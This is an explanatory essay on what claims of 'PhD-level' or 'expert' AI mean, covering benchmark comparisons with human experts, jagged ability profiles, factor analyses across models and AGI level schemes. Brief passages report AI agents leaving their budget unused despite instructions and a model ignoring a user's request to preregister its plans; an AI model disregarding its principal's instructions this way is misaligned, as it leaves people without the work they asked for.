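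Claus Wilke, whose essay the data visualization site FlowingData quotes, says that a PhD doesn't require exceptional intelligence and that models already have the tenacity it takes, "as long as somebody pays for the token budget" (the cost of running them). He thinks they lack the ability to reflect on their own work, to keep an accurate mental model of a topic and correct it over time, and to handle facts that few people have ever written about. FlowingData adds that most users wouldn't want a PhD-level assistant, because someone with a PhD answers a question with more questions and may take five to seven years to reply.

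Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called talk of PhD-level intelligence "nonsense" at a conference in September 2025, Tangermann reports in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*. He accepted that models had some abilities at that level, but said they didn't have them across the board and still made simple mistakes. According to Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"*, he also said that models lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, and that general intelligence was five to ten years away. Hassabis competes with OpenAI, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't refute it.

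His standard is partly too strict, because nobody with a doctorate performs at PhD level in everything. His points about simple mistakes and learning are better. People with PhDs rarely fail at tasks any adult can do, and employers hire them expecting them to be better at the job after a year.

Spencer Greenhalgh (2025), replying to Musk's claim, treats a PhD as evidence of commitment to the process of producing knowledge, not as a measure of what somebody knows. No test score could be PhD-level under that definition. The Conversation's *A PhD is an apprenticeship in research* (2026) makes a similar argument, but concedes that academics who scoffed at OpenAI's claim now routinely use ChatGPT much as they might once have relied on PhD students. A system can evidently be useful for a doctoral student's work even if it isn't like a doctoral student in other ways.

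### Reading papers and answering questions about them

*PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is close to a large version of Fortnow's oral exam. It has 784 questions about 100 AI research papers. To answer one, a system may have to read a value from a chart, follow a citation to another paper and then calculate something. The best system, a team of agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 38.8 per cent correctly, compared with 83.5 per cent for "PhD experts". Stanford HAI summarises this as the best agents scoring roughly half as high as PhD experts.

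The experts were three PhD candidates, who answered a subset of 200 questions. Using a subset doesn't affect the comparison, because its mix of questions is almost the same as the full set's. The published results for each type of question imply that the subset is 20 per cent easy, 48.5 per cent medium and 31.5 per cent hard. Weighting Gemini's results to match that mix gives 38.7 per cent.

In the breakdown, the gap lies in the hard questions with open answers, where Gemini scored about 14 per cent and the candidates 82. The candidates did nearly as well on these as on the easy ones, so Wang and colleagues' difficulty levels seem to reflect mostly what is hard for a machine, such as the number of separate steps and tools involved.

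Two facts weaken the comparison as evidence about "PhD-level" AI in 2026. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and several generations of models have come out since. The candidates could use GPT-4o and a search engine, so their 83.5 per cent is a score for people with access to AI.

### Two research projects that failed review

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resembles what it was trained on. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, got six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. Researchers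 who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale of 6. The record of the runs is more informative than the scores, because it separates the tasks that make up a research project:

| Task | How the agents did |
|---|---|
| Forming hypotheses | Much like the original authors' own first ideas |
| Engineering | Hundreds of experiments, with human help on one software bug |
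| Judging evidence | Dropped good ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data |
| Responding to criticism | Added caveats but kept the same approach |
| Writing up | Dense prose, and both papers over the nine-page limit |

On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It could consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision across the two projects. Many of the reviewer's complaints matched those the human experts made later, but the agents treated the fatal ones as no more serious than the minor ones.

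This fits Wilke's claim that models don't revise their picture of a topic. It fits less well with his remark about tenacity, because the token budget was paid for and both agents finished with more than half of it unused, even though they could see how much was left and had instructions to use it.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and have released the reviews. They also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures. The study still covers only two research questions and three main runs, and the researchers plan to test newer models.

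A more basic limit is that no doctoral student did the same task in the same six days. Human researchers needed months for the originals, and a top conference rejects most of what people submit. The agents fell well short of publishable research, but we can't tell from this how they rank among PhD students, many of whom would also produce something poor in a week.

AI-written papers have occasionally passed review. In 2025, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. Such successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because developers can submit many papers and report only the ones that pass. Review outcomes also depend partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

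### 722 mathematics manuscripts

The best evidence against Fortnow's objection appeared on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. They include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

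A Lean proof settles whether the conclusion follows from the formal statement. People still have to check whether the formal statement matches what the manuscript claims and whether the result is new and interesting. Outside mathematicians had hardly begun these checks a day after publication. The number of problems the model tried and failed to solve also matters, because 722 successes out of 1,000 attempts would indicate a very different level of ability from 722 out of a million.

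Even so, a doctorate in mathematics usually requires a few publishable new theorems. One of Fortnow's readers suggested defining PhD-level as the ability to generalize a published theorem on request and write up the result. If even a modest share of the manuscripts are correct, OpenAI's model has met that definition many times, and the claim that language models can't do original research is no longer true of mathematics.

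The contrast with Kirgis and colleagues probably has much to do with how easily the work can be checked. A computer can often check whether a proof is right, so a system can keep trying until it succeeds. No program could have detected that the data used by the agents in the other study were too artificial to settle the question. Fields differ widely in how much of their research a machine can check, and the answer to "can it do PhD research?" may vary as much.

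### Virologists, hackers and professionals

The 2025 paper on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, reported that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists. Each expert answered questions chosen for his or her own area, with access to the web. This comparison is much stronger than most and gives a real percentile rank among specialists. But o3 got only about 44 per cent of the questions right, against an average of about 22 per cent for the experts. A laboratory deciding whether to trust its advice needs to know both its rank and its score.

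The UK's AI Security Institute uses "expert" differently when it tests hacking skills. It sorts tasks into levels by the experience a person would need, and "expert" tasks typically require more than ten years. In late 2025 it reported that it had tested the first model to complete one. The label resembles Glaser and Klaus's ranks for machinists because it describes the work. It doesn't measure what share of people with ten years' experience would complete the same task, or how many expert tasks the model failed.

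OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, compares finished work. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, supplied tasks from their jobs along with their own solutions, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same occupation compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, was rated as good as or better than the human in just under half of the comparisons. By December OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for GPT-5.2.

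A model as good as a professional would "win or tie" more than 50 per cent of GDPval comparisons, because ties count in its favour. If a quarter of comparisons ended in ties, the break-even point would be 62.5 per cent. GDPval also gives each person and model a complete brief and one attempt, whereas at work a good part of an expert's value lies in noticing that the client has asked for the wrong thing.

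### Specialism, tools, time and pay

"Expert" can also mean the average expert or the best one. MMMU is a test of college-level questions with pictures and diagrams. OpenAI called o1, which scored 78.2 per cent, the first model to be "competitive with human experts" on it. Stanford HAI's report compares models with the best human expert, who scored 88.6 per cent, and the leading model of February 2026 was still slightly below that. On GPQA, the report compares models with the average expert. When a chart puts both tests on one scale, models therefore have to meet a higher standard on MMMU than on GPQA.

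The conditions for the human experts vary even more:

| Comparison | Experts | In their own specialism? | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's baseline for GPQA Diamond | PhD holders, number unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| PaperArena | 3 PhD candidates | AI papers, areas unpublished | GPT-4o and web search |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virologists | Yes | Web search |
| GDPval | Experienced professionals | Yes | Whatever the job normally allows |

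Specialism has the largest measured effect. On GPQA, specialists scored 31 points higher than experts from other fields, even though the outsiders could use the web. A developer could move a system from "below expert" to "far above expert" by comparing its chemistry answers with those of physicists instead of chemists.

A flat fee encourages experts to hurry, as it does crowdworkers, whereas a chemist at work might spend a week on one hard question. A model's performance doesn't depend on payment, but models often get extra attempts that human experts don't. On GPQA, the early version of o1 rose from 73.3 to 78.3 per cent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each question.

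The hardest condition to set is which tools the experts may use. A specialist without her reference books and software is tested on memory, which is seldom what an employer pays for. If she can use everything she uses at work, that now usually includes an AI system, as it did for the candidates in PaperArena, so the human baseline rises whenever the models improve. Stanford HAI describes a proposal for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. These would show whether adding an expert still improves on the system's own work, which is often what an employer has to decide.

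## What one placement says about other abilities

A high exam result is a much less reliable guide to an AI system's other abilities than to a person's. An employer who learns that an applicant came near the top in a hard mathematics exam will probably assume that she can also write a clear email, read a map and learn a new filing system. That assumption is usually safe, even though the exam tested none of these things. Many readers draw the same kind of conclusion about an AI system that has earned a gold medal or passed the bar exam.

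### Why one good result predicts another in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this the positive manifold: in a varied set of tests, every pair has a positive correlation. The correlation would be 0 if a person's score on one test were no help in predicting the other, and 1 if each person had the same standard score on both.

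*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between a wide range of mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. People with stronger verbal skills also tend to have better memories and spatial skills, and to think faster. Researchers have found the pattern in many cultures, and even in dogs and deer.

The stronger the correlation between two tests, the better a result on one predicts a result on the other. Suppose scores on tests A and B both follow a normal curve and have a correlation of *r*. Someone with a standard score of *z* on A has an expected standard score of *r* × *z* on B. Among people with the same score on A, standard scores on B are spread around that expectation with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

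A person at the 99th percentile on A has a standard score of 2.33. If *r* is 0.6, her expected score on B is 0.6 × 2.33 = 1.40, which is at the 92nd percentile. The spread around it is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so the median lies 1.40/0.8 = 1.75 of these smaller standard deviations below her expected score. Only about 4 per cent of people like her would fall below it. Here is the same person with other correlations:

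| Correlation between A and B | Expected place on B | Chance of falling below the median on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 97th percentile | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 92nd | 4% |
| 0.5 | 88th | 9% |
| 0.3 | 76th | 23% |
| 0 | 50th | 50% |

People with very uneven abilities are therefore rare. If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.6, only about one in 230,000 people at the 98th percentile on one test would be at or below the 1st on the other. Some of the models that Google's researchers tested in 2024 were about that uneven, scoring near the 98th percentile on the verbal part of an IQ test and near the 1st on the picture part.

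Psychologists still disagree about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman thought that a single general ability lay behind all the tests. Others have argued that each test draws on many small skills and that any two tests share some of them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the undisputed correlation between test scores from the claim, which many dispute, that it has a single cause.

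The employer's prediction works however that argument is settled, as long as the applicant comes from the kind of population in which psychologists measured the correlation. AI systems don't come from such a population. If nobody knows how two abilities are correlated in AI systems, a model at the 99th percentile of people on one could be at any percentile on the other. Even the 50th percentile in the last row would be a poor guess, because that is where the average person falls.

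### Jagged profiles

Andrej Karpathy gave the problem its usual name in 2024, when he wrote about "jagged intelligence". The Indian Express quotes him as saying that, "by human standards", some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, and "it's not always obvious which is which". In people, he said, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. A jagged profile is a set of abilities that is very uneven when each is compared with human ability.

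Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had used a similar phrase, the "jagged technological frontier", for the results of a 2023 experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) attributes the losses to consultants who misjudged whether a task was beyond GPT-4. A tool that was obviously bad at those tasks would have done less harm, because the consultants would have ignored it.

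At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think earned 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. On ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, the best model scored 50.1 per cent and people scored 90.1 per cent, according to R&D World's account of the Stanford HAI report. The Olympiad and ClockBench results may come from different models, but no model that took ClockBench scored higher than 50.1 per cent, however good it was at mathematics.

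The same account compares two results. On a chemistry test, leading models beat human chemists on average, but on a test of reproducing the results of astrophysics papers, the best systems score below 20 per cent. This contrast is weaker evidence of a jagged profile, because reproducing a paper is hard for people too, and without a human score one can't tell whether 20 per cent is bad.

A question that spread online in February 2026 asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, since the car has to get there too. The AI company Opper asked 53 models once each, and 42 said to walk. Yubo Li and colleagues then studied six open-source models and found that the short distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal of washing the car. IBM Think pointed out that the question is ambiguous about what the user wants. The car wash result is weaker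 evidence than the clock result, because Opper ran each model only once and some people would get the question wrong too.

Another weakness went away within months. ARC-AGI-3, which François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that untrained people can solve all of them, while the best AI score at the time was about half a per cent. By late July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30 per cent, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for running models, and 99.9 per cent with software whose memory-management features came from OpenAI.

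### Where the unevenness comes from

A small experiment shows that a system can excel at a skill and still fail at something any child could do. Bhatia (2026) trained a tiny language model on the 15 puzzle, which is solved by sliding numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order, and described the results in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*. He wrote the solutions to a million randomly scrambled puzzles as strings of symbols, and the model learned to predict the next symbol.

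It then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new puzzles. But when Bhatia gave it a puzzle one move from completion, it made a few wrong moves and then tried an illegal one. It also failed on a puzzle that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves probabilities above 97 per cent.

The training data explains this. Only about one random puzzle in three million is within 20 moves of its solution, so a million random puzzles would be unlikely to include even one. A human learner starts with nearly finished puzzles and works up to scrambled ones, but Bhatia's model learned from scrambled ones.

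Commercial models train on far more varied material, so they are unlikely to fail in exactly this way, but the general lesson probably still applies. A model is strong on what its training data covers heavily, which is often quite different from what people learn in childhood. For example, few people write down how to read a clock or why a car has to be at the car wash.

### Unevenness in late 2026

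Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on several long projects in November 2026, before its public release. He calls the model "Jagged AGI", meaning that it is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer but falls well behind them in some areas. He found these weaknesses hard to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

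| Project | How he rated it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A plan for a business that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects | Would have impressed him from a team of MBA students after a semester | He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business |
| A research paper on how registration fees affect the number of new companies | Ahead of what he expects from second-year doctoral students | It ran to 182 pages, and the model hadn't registered its plans in advance as he had asked |
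| A website recreating a 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden | Would have taken people months | The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells |

The paper ran to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick could get the website fixed in minutes by complaining, but the model hadn't noticed the problems itself. It could do the analysis but didn't see that the paper was too long. We would expect a student capable of that analysis to see it, because in people analytical skill and a sense of what to leave out tend to come together.

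This is one person's experience with one model, and he isn't sure how to interpret all of it. He wonders whether he caused some of the failures of taste by not saying what he wanted. He also relied partly on other AI systems to check the work, and nobody has fully checked the research paper.

### Do abilities go together across models?

The employer's inference could be justified for machines if they also have a positive manifold, meaning that those that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Researchers have looked for one by giving many models many tests and calculating the correlations, as psychologists do with people.

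Researchers usually summarize the correlations between test scores with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for them. If every pair of tests had the same correlation *r*, a single general factor would account for a share *r* of the variance, a measure of how much scores differ. This is why the average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 in people goes with a general factor that explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

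An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, slightly higher than in people, but a single factor described the results less well than three: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the ability to predict the next word). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting words, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a single general ability. With only 29 models, the statistical fit was poor.

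Ilić and Gignac studied many more models. They started with 3,862 from a public website, removed near-copies and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Models that did well on one test clearly tended to do well on the others. They also found a general factor, which explained 66 per cent of the variance according to Krakauer. The results hardly changed when they were less strict about removing near-copies.

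Later analyses give even higher figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers 83 models in six areas of creative work, such as storytelling. Krakauer used the 19 models with results on all five of his main benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
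| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| People, typical result | – | – | 40–50% |

The methods differ a little, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap from the human figure is too large for those differences to explain. Models that do well on one of these tests do well on the others more reliably than people do. Ilić and Gignac cite a 2024 proposal by Gignac and Szodorai to use the term "artificial general intelligence" for this pattern instead of for human-level ability. By that definition, even a weak model could have it. Ilić and Gignac chose the broader term "artificial general ability" because researchers still disagree about whether such systems are intelligent.

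*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one capability score per model predicts benchmark results well, but it also cites an analysis by Burnham that found a second component, which he named "Claudiness". This component describes models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's Claude models often were.

### Why the models' general factor need not be the human one

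Even a strong general factor among models doesn't justify predicting a model's place among people. In an invented example, three models take tests A and B. People average 70 points on A, with a standard deviation of 10, and 60 on B, with a standard deviation of 15.

| Model | Score on A | Place among people | Score on B | Place among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 16th percentile | 10 | Below the 1st |
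| Middling | 75 | 69th | 20 | Below the 1st |
| Strong | 90 | 98th | 30 | 2nd |

The correlation between A and B across the three models is exactly 1, and one factor explains all the variation in their scores. If we know that the strong model is best on A, we can correctly predict that it is best on B. Yet it is near the top of the human range on one test and near the bottom on the other. The correlation lets us predict which model will do better, but not its place among people, because that also depends on how good people are at B.

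*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) estimated the level of six AI systems on each of 18 abilities, such as memory, control of attention, understanding of objects and space, and social understanding. It used ADeLe's method, with its own rubrics for how much of each ability a question demands. Levels varied more between abilities than between model families, and competing companies' models tended to have similar strengths and weaknesses.

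That is what one would expect if the models share a profile that differs from the human one. But part of the unevenness could come from the rubrics. Prunty and colleagues judged by intuition what share of people would reach each level, so a system may look weak on an ability partly because the levels for that ability are too hard.

Correlations among models could also be this high without any single ability behind them, and the simplest of several possible reasons is time. If a researcher tested every pupil aged 5 to 15 in a school, height would correlate strongly with vocabulary, because older pupils are taller and know more words. Among the ten-year-olds alone, the correlation would nearly vanish. Krakauer's models date from 2019 to 2025, and the later ones were better at everything.

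Krakauer tried to allow for this by dividing the models into four periods. On a set of four tests, the main factor explained 92 per cent of the variance among the eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among the four released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began training models to reason at length. He sees this as a sign that models are becoming more specialized. Four models are far too few to show that, as he acknowledges, and one unusual model could change the figure greatly. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) also gives evidence against growing specialization, since one component explained 79.4 per cent of the variance among frontier models, the most advanced of their time. Release dates alone probably don't account for the general factor.

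Model size may also help explain why scores on different tests rise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the expectation that the main factor is a proxy for model size. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Companies also train their models on largely the same internet text and then tune them to do well on the same well-known benchmarks, so the scores rise together for reasons that don't apply to people.

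The results also depend on which tests are used. Psychologists' test batteries cover memory, reaction speed and spatial puzzles as well as words and numbers. The benchmarks in these studies are mostly written, exam-style questions, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its high figure as a sign that many of them measure the same thing. A correlation among these benchmarks can't show whether a model that does well on them can read a clock.

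### How people generalise from a machine's answers

People who use AI systems form an impression from a few answers and seldom look at correlations between abilities. Several experiments have measured how they form these impressions.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to tracking who swapped places in a football team.

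For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate, since a right answer about a television comedy is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. When they did change it, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict. Participants were more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues used these predictions to estimate how well eight models matched people's expectations. Their measure can weigh mistakes more or less heavily. When people use a model for anything they think it has a better than even chance of getting right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569. When one mistake cancels out 99 right answers, so that people use a model only if they are 99 per cent sure it will be right, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392.

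Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence. The reversal at high stakes is interesting, but the gap is only 0.013. The measure also adjusts for how many mistakes each model makes, so GPT-4's lower error rate doesn't improve its score. People might therefore misjudge GPT-4's mistakes slightly more often and still be harmed less by using it. The paper's examples of misplaced confidence are easier to interpret. After seeing Llama-2 answer an economics question correctly, people became more confident that it could do a simple sum, which it got wrong.

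Dreyfuss and Raux tested an explanation they call human projection, which is that people assume whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. They took 414 mathematics problems from TIMSS, the international school survey, and measured how many adults got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82 per cent right, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found the problems. It failed about a fifth of the easy ones and about a fifth of the hard ones.

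In a further test, 222 people predicted another person's results and 911 predicted ChatGPT's. For every extra 10 percentage points of adults who had failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of another person's chance by about 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by about 3.2. So they expected difficulty to matter less for ChatGPT than for a person, but only by about half. A failure on an easy problem also lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more than a failure on a hard one, although for ChatGPT neither was stronger evidence of low ability.

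Such beliefs can lead to bad decisions even after plenty of experience. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 problems, one at a time, and asked them to hand each one to a human or an AI. They marked the problems by colour:

| Type of problem | Human success rate | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (easy for people) | 78% | 66% |
| Green (hard for people) | 23% | 66% |

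Participants saw the result of each choice and then made a final decision about ten more problems of each colour. Giving the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI would produce about 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for people alone.

When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 55 per cent of participants chose the best division of work and 34 per cent used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73 per cent chose the best division and 15 per cent used it for everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result still suggests that presenting a system as human-like, as a school grade or a job title does, encourages people to expect a human pattern of abilities.

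Projection can also make people give up on a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. These answers were equally useless, but some were more reasonable than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more human mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the reasonable mistakes, 49 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw the strange ones. Yet most of Dewey's answers were very useful, and the strange mistakes weren't a sign that the rest were bad.

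People may expect even more consistency across abilities from a machine than from another person. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, then estimated how well a partner had done on the same questions. The partner was either a person or an AI system, matched for accuracy on each topic. Participants assumed that the AI's abilities were much more closely correlated than a person's, and they still assumed this after seeing its scores, although the correlations were in fact about equal. Someone with this expectation will more readily take a gold medal in mathematics as evidence of general brilliance when an AI wins it than when a person does.

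These experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, and people may have learned since then that chatbots fail in odd ways. The models have also changed, so an impression formed from last year's model may now be too pessimistic.

### Closing gaps and the human yardstick

Defenders of human placements can reply that the gaps close quickly. Every model failed ARC-AGI-3 in March, but the test was more than half solved by September. On the BabyVision picture puzzles, models nearly caught up with adults within months. If every weakness disappears soon after somebody points it out, a gold medal might signal general ability only slightly too early.

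A model can do well on one test and badly on a similar one partly because developers can work on a weakness once a benchmark has made it well known, while nobody works on a weakness that no test has revealed. Claude Fable 5 came close to adults on BabyVision but failed nearly all of another set of simple picture puzzles, which a reader who knew only the BabyVision result would have had no reason to expect.

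Gans offers a more theoretical reason why uneven abilities persist. He compares a model's abilities to a bridge whose pillars are the questions it can answer reliably. The planks between pillars sag, and longer planks are more dangerous. If half the gaps are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average gap is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long planks, so the average gap she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users therefore run into a model's weak areas more often than a simple average would suggest.

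Doubling the number of pillars shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, but the user still spends 80 per cent of the distance on the longer ones. Gans concludes that making models bigger improves their average reliability but leaves them just as uneven in relative terms. This follows from his assumption that new pillars appear evenly along the bridge, but developers can put them where the gaps are. The absolute lengths also matter more to the person crossing. If she can safely cross any gap under 6 metres, the original bridge was too dangerous and the new one is safe, though just as uneven. Similarly, a model could remain jagged while its weakest ability rose above that of most people. Mollick's trials suggest that the best models are approaching that point in some kinds of computer work but haven't reached it in judgement.

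Another objection is that AI looks "jagged" only when people are the yardstick. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic and useless at everything else, and nobody finds this strange. If tests were designed around what language models do well, people would look jagged, because they can read a clock at a glance but can't recall a passing remark from a book they read ten years ago. Krakauer argues for replacing the single scale with a description of which dimensions of ability a system has and how many, so that humans, animals and machines could each be strong in different places.

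This seems right to me as a point about intelligence in general, but it doesn't justify concluding from a model's gold medal that it can do office work, because people designed office work for people. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers test applicants only on what distinguishes one from another, such as qualifications and specialist skills, and assume that any adult can follow a conversation or find the right button on a screen. Interviewers don't ask candidates whether they can read a clock because, until now, every candidate who could answer the other questions could also do that.

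## Placing a system on many abilities at once

One good result can be a poor guide to a system's other abilities, so it makes sense to test many abilities and place the system among people on each. The best-known proposals come from researchers trying to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for an AI system that can do roughly the range of thinking people can. They disagree about which people to compare a system with, how well it has to do and how much weakness to allow, so a system can count as general under one definition and fall far short under another.

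### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes rating a system by how well it performs and by whether it is "narrow" (made for a clearly defined task or set of tasks) or "general".

| Level | How well the system has to do | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | As well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
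| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled" means that the comparison group has the ability being tested, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in it. This stops a system from earning a high rank by beating people who never learned the skill. But someone still has to decide who counts as skilled. GPT-4's bar exam score was at about the 62nd percentile of first-time takers and between the 45th and 48th of those who passed. It was therefore Competent at the exam if skilled adults are people who have studied law, but just short of Competent if they are people who have qualified.

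Morris and colleagues make this mistake themselves when they rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. That compares it with the general public, but the Expert level requires performance in the top tenth of people who can draw.

The rule for breadth is vaguer. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share counts as most, but they expect it to be very high and below 100 per cent, because generally intelligent people also fail at some tasks. They also write that finding tasks people can typically do but a system can't is enough to show that the system hasn't reached a level. By that test, a model that can't read a clock wouldn't qualify, however many other tasks it passed. Perhaps they mean that testers should look for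 ordinary failures first and award the level when the remaining ones are too odd to matter. They proposed no set of tasks against which to check this reading.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to rating performance on five levels but breadth only as "narrow" or "general". Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers levels of generality instead. These would help describe a model that can do two-thirds of office tasks, which is neither narrow nor general.

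### A well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of mental abilities. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of factor analysis and which underlies most major IQ tests. Each of the ten broad abilities is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

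| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points for the first four abilities and 21 of the 60 for the others. It scored zero for storing memories, which was tested with questions about details from an earlier conversation, such as the name of someone the user introduced yesterday.

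These are points for passing tasks, so 57 is not a percentile, and the pass marks come from many sources. A model earns both points for science if it gets a 5, the top grade, in two of the three sciences on the Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school pupils take for college credit. A 5 often corresponds to the 80th percentile or better of those who sit the exam. Part of the commonsense score requires more than 85 per cent on a public benchmark. The "well-educated adult" standard is therefore based partly on the results of strong high-school pupils who chose to take a science exam and partly on a threshold that the researchers picked.

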